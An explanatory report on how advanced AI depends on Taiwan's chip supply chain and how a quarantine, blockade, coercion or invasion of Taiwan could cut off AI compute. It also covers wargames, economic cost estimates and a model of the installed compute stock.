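# What losing Taiwan's chips would mean for AI development and export controls

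## Why does advanced AI depend on chips made in Taiwan?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Researchers count it in arithmetic operations or, more loosely, in chips. Nearly all the compute behind today's most capable models comes from AI chips, which are processors with circuits designed for the arithmetic these models need. Most of those chips pass through factories in Taiwan, an island of 23 million people about 160 km off the coast of China, which claims it as its territory.

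Training a model means passing huge amounts of text, images and other data through it and gradually adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, to improve its predictions. A frontier training run, which produces one of the most capable models of its time, uses a very large number of linked chips for weeks or months. Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference, and it doesn't change the parameters. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but the total grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks. The same chips can usually do both jobs, so when supply is short, using more of them for one leaves fewer for the other.

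The US company Nvidia is the largest seller of AI chips. It reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. Its newest platform, Vera Rubin, combines Rubin GPUs (graphics processing units, the processors most AI models run on) with Vera central processors in a single rack. Vera Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

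### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs the Vera Rubin platform, but other companies manufacture it. Nvidia (May 2026) reported hundreds of supply-chain partners for it, with more than 350 factories in 30 countries, and 150 of those partners were in Taiwan. Sherry Hsiao cites those 150 partners in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (September 2026) to argue that the US AI industry cannot grow without Taiwan. That count alone is weak evidence, because a supplier of cooling parts counts as much as the company that makes the processor. The case for dependence rests on where each production step happens and who else could do it.

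The supply chain starts in the United States, where Nvidia's engineers design the processor. Taiwan has a smaller share of this work. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) puts it at an estimated 18.7% of the world chip-design market in 2025, while US firms held about 69% in 2024. (Tung is Taiwan's representative to Singapore and has an interest in stressing the island's importance, though most of the figures come from market researchers and Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute.) Designers usually settle a chip's design one to three years ahead and fit it to one manufacturer's process, so moving it to another manufacturer means redoing much of the work.

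Nvidia then sends the design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. Nvidia's *Proxy Statement for the 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026) names two foundries, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and South Korea's Samsung. The foundry uses light to print a pattern on a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, then adds or etches away material. It repeats these steps until billions of transistors cover the surface, then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. Foundries label successive processes 5, 4 or 3 nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer, denser processes. The newest processes in volume production are called the leading edge. According to Tung, AI chips are moving from 4 nm to 3 nm between late 2025 and 2026.

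Dependence on one company is greatest at this step. The research group Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of advanced fabrication. TSMC's 5/4 nm and 3 nm lines were also fully booked in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026).

The processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough to keep up with it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this by stacking memory dies and placing the stack right beside the processor. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung had 50% and 33% of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, and the US company Micron had 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Micron makes much of its HBM in Taiwan, so the island's share of finished HBM is probably no higher than Micron's 18%. Taiwan also supplies base dies, the logic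 chips that sit under each HBM stack and manage traffic between memory and processor. TSMC makes them for memory companies, though Samsung can make its own. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported in June that Samsung was also the first to get the newest generation, HBM4, through validation, which secured it a place on the Rubin platform, while SK Hynix's mass production slipped to the third quarter.

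Advanced packaging joins processor and memory into one AI chip. TSMC's main method is CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). TSMC first attaches the processor and memory dies to an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring that carries data between them. TSMC or a contractor then bonds the interposer to a larger substrate, which connects the assembly to a circuit board. In the past, TSMC mostly contracted out this second step. In August 2026 it reportedly decided to send out more of the delicate interposer work as well, to independent packaging and testing companies (OSATs) including Taiwan's ASE (TrendForce, *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs*, 2026).

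Taiwan has roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity, by an illustrative calculation, as no published figure gives its share. Press estimates in TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) put TSMC's own capacity at 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month in 2026, with another 50,000 to 60,000 from outside packagers. All seven of TSMC's advanced packaging sites are in Taiwan, according to Tung's December 2025 list of its plants. The calculation leaves out ASE's Taiwanese plants, which would raise the share. Even processors made in US factories have to go to Taiwan for this packaging, according to a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*.

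Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory limited AI chip output more than fabrication did in 2025. It estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply that year, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. The rest of the dies went into phones, PCs and other products. Fabrication has since become a constraint as well, with the 3 nm and 5/4 nm lines full by mid-2026.

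Testing happens at several points because one faulty die can spoil an expensive package. Stress tests simulate years of heavy use and weed out parts that fail, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *Why Taiwan's Semiconductor Success Is About Much More Than TSMC* (2026). King Yuan Electronics, a Taiwanese testing specialist, is among the chip partners that Nvidia lists for Vera Rubin. Tung puts Taiwan's estimated share of the world packaging and testing market at 48.1% in 2025, down from 55–58% in the decade to 2021. That figure mostly reflects the revenue of independent firms and leaves out much of TSMC's own packaging, which matters most for AI.

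The last step is building the server. Contract manufacturers mount the chips on boards, add networking, power and cooling, and build the racks that go into data centres. The biggest of these manufacturers are Taiwanese, including Foxconn (Hon Hai), Quanta and Wistron. Nvidia says more than a million rack components for Vera Rubin come together in Taiwan from 25 factory sites. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, writes that Taiwan makes around 90% of the world's AI servers, but this figure does not separate work on the island from work in Taiwanese firms' plants abroad. The share made on the island is probably much lower. Tung describes Foxconn, Wistron and others as moving AI server work from the US–Mexico border region to Texas, and Nvidia's filing describes an expansion into the United States and Latin America.

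Epoch AI estimates that the foundry makes the processor die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging takes place about eight weeks before it ships.

Buying from Nvidia's competitors would still mean depending on Taiwan. Hsiao points out that AMD's Helios AI system relies on Taiwanese packaging and server firms, and that OpenAI went to TSMC for Jalapeño, its first in-house AI chip. Nvidia itself plans to spend about $150 billion a year in Taiwan, up from $10–15 billion five years ago, according to a Reuters report carried by Telegraph India in June 2026.

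### What the 90% figure covers

The evidence supports the claim that Taiwan makes about 90% of leading-edge chips, but not that it makes about 90% of all chips. The *Taiwan Country Commercial Guide*, from the US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration, credits Taiwan with more than 90% of leading-edge manufacturing but only "over 60%" of foundry revenue. Its share is smaller still across all chip factories, including those for memory, sensors and the simple controllers in cars and appliances. Taiwan had 18% of the world's wafer-fabrication capacity in 2022, behind China's 24% and just ahead of South Korea and Japan at 17% each. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, expects China to have the largest installed capacity in both 2026 and 2027.

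Much of the variation in published figures for TSMC's market share comes from differences in how the market is defined. The market research firm IDC (2026), for example, expects TSMC to take 44% of a wider market that also includes companies that make their own non-memory chips.

| What the share measures | Period | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication at 3–5 nm | 2025 | about 90% (TSMC) | Epoch AI |
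| Foundry market | 2025, estimate | 78.6% (Taiwan) | Tung |
| Foundry revenue | second quarter of 2026 | 72.5% (TSMC) | TrendForce |
| Capacity at 16 nm and finer | 2021 | 68% (Taiwan) | Tung |
| Foundry market, wider definition | 2026, forecast | 44% (TSMC) | IDC |
| All wafer-fabrication capacity | 2022 | 18% (Taiwan) | Tung |

TSMC's share of advanced chip production differs from Taiwan's because TSMC has factories abroad. Tung writes that more than 90% of TSMC's total capacity, and an even larger part of its advanced output, was in Taiwan in late 2025. If TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips and makes at least 90% of those in Taiwan, Taiwan's share would be between 81% and 90%. This range is illustrative, and the figure for TSMC's share is uncertain because Epoch AI uses it as an input to its estimates and does not derive it.

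TSMC's lead also depends on which chips count as leading-edge. Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). For AI, 3–5 nm is the relevant range for now, and TSMC's lead there is not seriously disputed.

### Why a foundry's skill is hard to copy

Samsung and Intel have large budgets and can buy the same machines as TSMC, yet they have won little of the advanced AI chip business. Most analysts attribute this to yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. Suppose a wafer holds 60 large AI dies. A factory with an 80% yield gets 48 working processors from it. A factory with a 40% yield gets 24 from the same silicon and machine time, so each one costs about twice as much and an order takes twice as long to fill. Large dies tend to have lower yields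 because a larger area is more likely to contain a fatal defect.

Companies seldom publish their yields, so outside estimates come largely from analysts and customers. The available estimates favour TSMC. *TSMC Gains Foundry Share But Others Lose Ground*, Lapedus's article on results for the third quarter of 2025, called both Intel's and Samsung's 2 nm yields questionable. Tung also reports that yield stability remains a problem for Samsung's 2 nm process. Intel and Samsung were the first to sell 2 nm devices, but these doubts about yield make that a poor guide to who can supply millions of large processors.

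Raising yield is slow because engineers have to trace each type of defect back through a very long sequence of steps, change a setting, and wait weeks to see the result. A foundry with more customers gets more practice at this. TSMC made 11,878 different products for 522 customers in 2024, using 288 process technologies. TSMC also earns more to spend on the next generation of process technology. Its gross margin in the third quarter of 2025 was 59.5%, compared with 22.0% at SMIC, China's largest foundry.

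The tools come from a handful of companies outside Taiwan. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns and cost more than $150 million each, according to equipment vendors cited in a TrendForce news item. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States supply much of the equipment for depositing, etching and inspecting layers. Japanese firms make about three-quarters of high-end photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Samsung and Intel use the same suppliers, so TSMC's lead over them cannot come from its tools. Tools do account for much of its lead over SMIC, which has no EUV machines and must use older lithography that lowers its yield and raises its costs. CoWoS needs no EUV machines and takes less capital per unit of capacity, which may be one reason TSMC can hand parts of it to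 outside packagers.

Skilled workers and nearby suppliers are harder to acquire. Taiwan's government set up the Industrial Technology Research Institute in 1973, licensed chip technology from the US company RCA in 1976, and opened a science park in Hsinchu in 1980, near universities and the institute. TSMC was founded in 1987. The Global Taiwan Institute argues that the resulting exchange between manufacturers, equipment suppliers and researchers depends on their being close together, and that nobody can reproduce it at scale without the surrounding network. When a machine fails or a batch of chemicals is bad, the supplier's engineers can reach the foundry quickly. TSMC keeps nearly 7,000 research staff in Taiwan, and local universities run courses with chip firms to train future staff. Even so, the industry needs an estimated 193,000 more skilled workers in 2026.

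The Stimson Center, a US think tank, concludes that the United States could build advantages similar to Taiwan's but would probably take decades. That estimate may be too long for individual factories, because TSMC's plant in Arizona has made 4 nm chips in volume since around the end of 2024. But TSMC brought its existing process and experience to Arizona, which a competitor starting from its own process would not have.

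Because so few companies can make advanced chips or the machines behind them, governments can restrict who gets either. An export control is a law that requires a government licence to send listed goods, technology or services to certain countries or buyers. The two kinds that matter for AI limit sales of finished AI processors and sales of the machines (above all lithography machines), software and know-how a country could use to make such processors itself. According to Nvidia's filing, US restrictions on its products began in August 2022, and whether a chip now needs a licence for China depends on properties including its total processing performance and the speed of its links to memory and to other chips.

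## What could cut off the supply, and how completely?

A blockade or invasion of Taiwan could keep chips from nearly everyone, whereas export controls keep them from particular buyers. A cut-off is any event that stops most chip exports from the island for months or longer, either because finished chips can't leave or because the factories lack power, materials, spare parts or staff. China could cause one in four main ways: a coast-guard quarantine, a naval blockade, coerced political control or an invasion. Only an invasion would be likely to wreck the factories, but a blockade could shut them within weeks. Taiwan imports roughly 98% of its energy, according to *Power Under Pressure* (2025), a panel discussion at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank.

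### Quarantine

In a quarantine, China's coast guard would order ships bound for Taiwan to stop for inspection, and perhaps planes too. Beijing would present this as law enforcement in its own territory. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, stressed in *Report Launch* (2025), an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, that a quarantine, unlike a blockade, is not an act of war. Other countries would therefore find it harder to justify a military response.

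A quarantine would not necessarily cut off chips or fuel, because inspectors could let both through. Bloomberg Economics (2026) describes a version in which Chinese forces stop only selected vessels. The bigger risk is that shipping companies stay away. In the CSIS wargame scenario, China boards and seizes several ships, and commercial traffic to Taiwan then ceases (Cancian 2025, *Lights Out?*). Shippers and their insurers avoided the area when China held large exercises around the island in August 2022 (Collins and Erickson 2023, *Silicon Hegemon*).

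Fuel is the weak point in Taiwan's chip supply, because gas, coal and oil have to arrive by ship, while finished AI chips are light and valuable enough to leave by air. FDD and a Taipei research centre ran an "energy siege" exercise in which China reduced deliveries of liquefied natural gas (LNG) through regulatory pressure rather than a sudden blockade. Taipei Times (2025) reported that cutting LNG deliveries to almost nothing would halve the capacity of Taiwan's grid and force the government to choose between civilian services and industry, including TSMC.

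A short quarantine would probably delay chip shipments without cutting them off. *If China Attacks Taiwan* (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a quarantine of Taiwan's main ports that lasts several weeks. US warships escort merchant ships through without incident, and both sides back down after dozens of Chinese and Taiwanese deaths. The scenario is a premise for studying the costs to China, not a forecast. If factories kept running during such a quarantine, exporters could probably clear the backlog within weeks. Taiwan has started to practise escorting merchant ships, and its navy and coast guard brought one into eastern ports in August 2026 (*Taiwan Navy, Coast Guard hold first joint anti-blockade drill*, Focus Taiwan, 2026).

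### Blockade

In a blockade, warships, aircraft, submarines or mines would stop most traffic in both directions. CSIS ran 26 wargames of a blockade set in 2028. China could use four levels of force, from boarding ships without opening fire to attacking Taiwan and US forces. Taiwan and the United States also had four, from defending Taiwan's own waters to striking the Chinese mainland. The organisers fixed these levels in advance in 21 games, and in the other five the players could escalate or negotiate. Each game could run for up to 20 weekly turns. Models calculated how many merchant ships were available, how many got through, and how the cargo they delivered affected Taiwan's electricity and economy.

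Natural gas ran out in about 10 days in every scenario. Without new deliveries, coal lasted seven weeks and oil lasted 20 weeks. If nothing got through, electricity production fell to 20% of normal by week nine, enough only for emergency services. With bigger stocks and other preparations, production was still 80% of normal in week eight. Taiwan is adding some storage, and by 2027 its law will require 14 days of liquefied natural gas reserves, according to the news site Domino Theory.

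TSMC uses about 8% of Taiwan's electricity. If electricity generation fell to 20% of normal, for example, TSMC would need 40% of what was left to run at full output. No government could supply that while hospitals and water pumps were short of power.

In war games of a Chinese blockade, Chinese submarines and mines destroyed 40% of the ships heading for Taiwan when US forces stayed out, even when Taiwan's military made its greatest effort. With US forces, convoys kept Taiwan supplied in most scenarios, often with heavy losses. In one of these games, the United States and Taiwan lost more than 100 merchant ships, and electricity dropped to 35% of normal before it recovered. In another, with a hardened grid and many ships available, power met most of the island's demand, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025). Two of the five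 free-play games ended in general war.

The games measured cargo and electricity, so they give only indirect evidence about chips. They do suggest that Taiwan could hold out against a blockade and still lose months of chip production. CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan* estimates that even a 50% cut in trade into Taiwan would do serious damage, especially if it included most fuel.

Outside Taiwan, the shortage would arrive quickly. Bloomberg Economics expects chip inventories to run out within weeks. But Mickle's New York Times investigation, *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, describes a confidential 2022 industry study that found many of the biggest US technology companies could operate for several months. Buyers couldn't easily switch suppliers in that time because using a different chip means changing software and repeating certification, according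 to Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026).

Recovery could start once the blockade ended, if the factories were intact. Bloomberg Economics thinks idle factories could take months to resume exports. Epoch AI puts the lead time from processor die to finished chip at 16 weeks, so, as a rough illustration, a factory restarting with nothing in progress would ship no AI chips for about four months. Bloomberg Economics expects a full blockade to end well short of a year because the costs and the risk of escalation are high.

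### Coerced political control

China might instead pressure Taiwan into giving up control of its chip industry while the factories keep running. Collins and Erickson describe a hypothetical case in 2027 in which China holds months of live-fire exercises around the island and makes ships and planes stop at Chinese ports and airports first. Xi Jinping assures TSMC's suppliers and customers that their shipments are safe. Taiwan's food and fuel stocks shrink, and TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. Chinese state-backed buyers then offer to purchase 51% of the company, and Beijing promises to protect traffic once the deal closes.

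In this case, chips might keep flowing, but Beijing would decide who got them. Collins and Erickson consider the scenario unlikely but very dangerous for the United States, because customers that depend on TSMC might accept the new owner rather than go without chips. They also describe how this arrangement could fail. Foreign governments could cut off the software, machines and chemicals that TSMC depends on. Its engineers might refuse to work for a Chinese-controlled company, or quietly sabotage equipment. Even slightly careless work could ruin output, because TSMC's advantage is its precision.

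Collins and Erickson later widened the argument in *Annexation of Taiwan* (2024), concluding that coercive unification would probably disrupt technology supply chains for years. The disruption would be worst if there was fighting, or if a US-led group of countries placed an embargo on the captured industry. So the length of the loss would depend as much on decisions by the US, Japanese and Dutch governments as on events in Taiwan.

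### Invasion

An invasion would stop exports almost at once. Bloomberg Economics expects it to begin with missile strikes on Taiwan, and possibly on nearby US bases, while Chinese forces blockade the island. The attack could come with little warning, because China holds military exercises near Taiwan so often that preparations might look routine. In that case, chip buyers would have little time to stockpile.

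CSIS ran an earlier wargame of an invasion 24 times, which Cancian and Heginbotham describe in *The First Battle of the Next War*. In most runs the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the landing, but they lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of service members, and the fighting devastated Taiwan's economy. Even a failed invasion could therefore cut off most of the world's supply of advanced chips.

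Several things would threaten the factories at once:

- **Damage.** Many military targets are close to industrial sites, and Bloomberg Economics thinks some damage to chip factories may be unavoidable. Mickle notes that much of the industry is in Hsinchu, next to the beaches best suited to a landing.
- **Loss of power and connections.** Cyberattacks or cut undersea cables could stop a factory that no missile had hit.
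- **Deliberate disabling.** Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave its factories "not operable". In May 2024, Bloomberg News reported that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could disable its machines in Taiwan remotely.
- **Loss of staff.** Engineers might flee, stay at home during the fighting, or refuse to work for an occupier.
- **Loss of parts and servicing.** Foreign suppliers could stop sending chemicals, spare parts and technicians.

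China would be unlikely to get much leading-edge production out of captured factories, even undamaged ones, because they would lose their servicing and skilled staff. Older production lines, which don't need EUV machines, might be easier to keep running. If the factories survived and Taiwan stayed independent, the engineers and suppliers could return, and production might resume within months. If the factories were destroyed, recovery would take years, because companies would have to replace both the buildings and the trained workforce.

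A war would also hit suppliers outside Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics assumes damage to port capacity in Japan and South Korea, which could delay shipments of photoresist and high-bandwidth memory. It estimates that South Korea's economy would shrink by 23%.

China would not have to go through the four scenarios in order. Eric Heginbotham, who helped run both sets of CSIS games, told FlightGlobal that China would probably not move from a blockade to an invasion. Either operation would use up ships and aircraft that China needed for the other, and a blockade would also end any chance of a surprise invasion.

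### What the Hormuz closure tested

Taiwan's chipmakers faced an energy shock in 2026. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped. This removed about 20% of the world's LNG supply and raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70%. Taiwan gets 30–40% of its electricity from gas.

Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) judged in April that AI chip production would survive even a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, which would have cost about $3 billion at average industrial prices, or under 3% of its revenue. TSMC keeps more than half its revenue as operating profit, and Nvidia's margins are higher still, so either company could absorb a doubling of power prices. Prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten the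 factories. Chipmakers can also outbid most other buyers for helium, which they use for cooling and of which the Gulf supplies about a third. The author described this as quick research by a non-specialist in energy.

Later evidence fits the forecast. TSMC's most advanced lines stayed full, and Nvidia's sales were still growing fast in the quarter to October. Given the 16-week lead time, TSMC would have made most of the processors sold that quarter between about April and July. Taiwan also turned to alternatives, starting up idle coal plants, buying coal from Indonesia and Australia, and replacing Qatari helium with more expensive US supplies, according to a Barron's article in Mint.

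A blockade of Taiwan would stop Indonesian coal and US helium along with Gulf gas, as well as chemicals and machine parts. After Hormuz closed, fuel cost more, but ships could still deliver it, and TSMC could pay almost any price. In a blockade, few ships would come at any price, and the finished chips would also have trouble leaving. Epoch AI wrote that Taiwan's energy shortage would have to be catastrophic, not just severe, to interrupt the supply of AI chips. In the CSIS games, a complete blockade made the shortage catastrophic in about two months.

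In 2026 the International Energy Agency released 400 million barrels of oil to soften the Hormuz shock, but no similar reserve of semiconductors exists.

### What it would cost

The best-known estimate is that a war over Taiwan would cost the world $10 trillion. Bloomberg Economics published it in January 2024, in *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, and raised it to $10.6 trillion in February 2026. The estimate includes losses from missing chips, disrupted trade and falling financial markets. It assumes that output in each industry that uses chips falls in line with chip supply. Losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the most advanced logic chips and 31% of less advanced ones.

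The main alternative is a 2022 study by the consulting firm McKinsey, commissioned by the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies. McKinsey projected that losing Taiwan's chips would cut US output by 11% and China's by 16%.

| Estimate | Scenario | World | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | US–China war, first year | −9.6% | −6.6% | −11% |
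| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | One-year blockade | −5.3% | −3.2% | −8.9% |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | Higher tensions, no major crisis | −0.2% | −0.2% | −0.6% |
| Industry study, 2022 (Mickle) | Loss of Taiwan's chips | not reported | −11% | −16% |
| Institute for Economics and Peace, 2023 | Blockade, first year | −2.8% | not reported | about −7% |

These figures differ by more than the scenarios can explain. The industry study estimates a larger U.S. loss from missing chips alone than Bloomberg Economics does from a full war with China. The Institute for Economics and Peace estimates that a blockade would cost the world $2.7 trillion (Taipei Times, 2023), about half of Bloomberg Economics' estimate as a share of GDP. The research firm Rhodium Group counts only losses to chip-using industries, which it puts at about $1.6 trillion for a year-long blockade. The Stimson Center's *Would Anyone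 “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* calls the Rhodium estimate conservative.

The loss would depend heavily on how far companies could work around a missing part. Manufacturers call a component a "golden screw" if production stops without it. Bloomberg Economics calculates that a war would cost more than 15% of world GDP if every chip-dependent industry halted completely, but stockpiles and substitutes would reduce the loss. The industry study's full method isn't public, and Biden administration officials encouraged the study while seeking money for US factories, so its 11% figure needs some caution and may be too high. Bloomberg Economics may have underestimated the loss for the United States, as the firm warns that its model could understate a market crash because US shares and investment depend so heavily on AI.

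The 62% figure also understates the loss for AI, because TSMC's share is about 90% in the narrower range of processes that AI chips use.

### How likely is it?

Forecasts have focused on 2027 since March 2021, when Admiral Philip Davidson, then head of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told senators that the threat to Taiwan could materialise "in the next six years". US officials believed Xi Jinping wanted his military to be able to take Taiwan by then, though that did not mean he had decided to attack. In July 2023 the heads of the CIA and US national intelligence told the chief executives of Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm that China's military spending could mean a move on Taiwan in 2027. But in March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, said in the annual threat assessment that US agencies did not expect an invasion in 2027.

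Collins and Erickson, who are more pessimistic, predicted in July 2024 that China would probably attempt annexation before 2030 unless the United States invested much more in deterrence. Bloomberg Economics concluded in February 2026 that war was probably not imminent but that the risk was rising. It rated the probability of war over five years "low" and that of a blockade "very low", according to The Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*. It rated both higher tensions and a continuation of the status quo "medium".

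In early November 2026, China held a large unannounced exercise across the western Pacific and around Taiwan, with more than 100 navy and coast-guard vessels at its peak. A senior Taiwanese security official told Reuters that the deployment was larger than Justice Mission 2025, China's last named exercise against Taiwan, and that its scale suggested China was rehearsing a blockade and wider operations. About 70 vessels remained on 13 November, according to AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026), which carried the Reuters report. The official was anonymous and represented a government with an interest in stressing the threat. China called its aircraft carrier's part in the exercise routine. Xi urged peaceful reunification in a speech on 12 November, and a week later warned President Trump of "great turbulence" over Taiwan,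 as ABC News reported in *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026).

A quarantine is the hardest of the four to place on Bloomberg Economics' scale, because a limited inspection regime could fit two of its categories. Bloomberg rates a blockade, which can begin with customs inspections, "very low". Its "medium" case, higher tensions, includes Chinese attempts to control what moves through the waters and airspace around Taiwan. Eyck Freymann of the Hoover Institution, a US think tank, argues in Mint that the wars of 2026 have made Beijing more inclined to act against Taiwan without military force, which would make the milder forms of pressure more likely than an invasion.

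## How much computing power would be left for training?

A cut-off would stop new AI chips from arriving, but the chips already in data centres (the installed stock) would keep working. This stock would shrink slowly as chips failed. The bigger loss would be the growth that AI companies had planned for, because the stock has been more than doubling every year.

A simple model separates the two effects:

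*next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − loss rate) + delivered share × planned additions*

The loss rate is the fraction of the stock that breaks or that owners retire in a year. Planned additions are the chips that would have arrived without a cut-off. The delivered share is the fraction of those chips that still arrives, for example from factories outside Taiwan.

Suppose the stock of computing power is 100, it normally triples each year, and 5% of it is lost each year. Without a cut-off, it would reach 300 after one year, which requires 205 in additions because only 95 of the original 100 survive. With no deliveries, the stock would be 95 after one year, or 32% of the trend. After two years it would be about 90, or 10% of the trend level of 900. If a tenth of the planned additions still arrived, the stock would be 115.5 after one year, or about 38% of the trend.

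In the example with no deliveries, AI companies lose two-thirds of the compute they expected to have, but only 5% of the compute they already use.

### Putting in current estimates

Epoch AI counts compute in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts one of Google's seventh-generation TPUs as about 2.3 H100s.

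Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The five largest designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You (2026) found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held through 2026, designers would sell about 33 million H100-equivalents this year, bringing the total to about 53 million. This illustrative estimate implies that the stock grew about 2.7-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026, close to the 2.6-fold growth that Jason Li (2026) reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

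Growth was much faster in 2023, when additions rose roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the gap before Nvidia's Rubin chips began shipping. Google's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

At the same pace, designers would sell about 83 million H100-equivalents in 2027, more than in all previous years combined. If no new chips arrived from the start of 2027 and 5% of the stock were lost each year, the stock would be about 50 million at the end of 2027, or 38% of the 133 million on trend. At the end of 2028 it would be about 48 million, or 14% of the trend. These shares are higher than the 32% and 10% in the first example because growth is now closer to 2.5-fold a year than threefold.

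The table changes one input at a time. The starting stock of 53 million is set to 100.

| Inputs | Stock after one year | Share of trend after one year | Share of trend after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold growth, 5% loss, no deliveries | 95 | 38% | 14% |
| Twofold growth | 95 | 48% | 23% |
| Threefold growth | 95 | 32% | 10% |
| No losses | 100 | 40% | 16% |
| 20% loss a year | 80 | 32% | 10% |
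| A tenth of planned additions arrive | 111 | 44% | 23% |
| A quarter of planned additions arrive | 134 | 54% | 36% |

The growth rate greatly affects the gap between the stock and the trend, but not the compute that companies would actually have. That depends mostly on the share of planned additions that is delivered. Planned additions for one year are about one and a half times the whole stock, so just over 3% of them would make up for a 5% loss, and a quarter would let the stock keep growing by about a third in the first year. How much could be delivered depends mainly on plants outside Taiwan.

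Errors in the size of the stock matter less. Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals for chip sales run from about two-thirds to one and a half times its central estimate. If Epoch AI has overestimated sales by a similar proportion every year, the stock and the planned additions are both too high, and the shares in the table stay about the same.

The choice of measure matters more. Peak operations are a poor guide to how many customers a chip can serve, because serving long tasks also depends on memory and on the speed of the links between chips. Li used an index that takes these into account, and found that capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about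 73% of this capacity but only 50% of peak operations. One GB300, a late Blackwell chip, has about eight times the modelled inference capacity of an H200, the improved version of the H100. But when Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, the GB300 achieved about half the calculated throughput.

If agentic inference capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, a complete cut-off would leave it at only about 21% of its trend level after one year, compared with 38% for peak operations. The 21% figure is probably too low, because Epoch AI expects growth to slow and Rubin's gain over the GB300 is only about 2.2-fold per chip. If capacity grew 3.3-fold, as new sales of it did in the year to mid-2026, the share would be about 29%. Companies would therefore notice the missing chips sooner in services for customers than in training.

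### Chips that are not yet running

The number of installed chips could keep growing for several months after a cut-off, because the 53 million figure includes chips that have been sold but not yet installed. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installing hardware took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks.

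With the same lags, between 33 million and 42 million H100-equivalents would be running at the end of 2026, and another 11 to 20 million would be waiting to be installed. If owners installed all of them, the compute in use would rise by 27% to 62% before it began to fall. With the shorter lag, it would also be closer to the trend, with about 50 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2027, just under half of the roughly 105 million there would be without a cut-off.

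Some of the waiting chips would be vulnerable to a cut-off. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia and other sellers may record a sale when they deliver to a server manufacturer, before the cloud company receives anything. The largest server manufacturers are Taiwanese, so some of the chips in the count could be in Taiwanese factories when exports stop. Dies and packages that TSMC had not finished would be stuck in Taiwan too. Chips that had already reached a data centre might still need racks, cooling parts or network switches from Taiwan.

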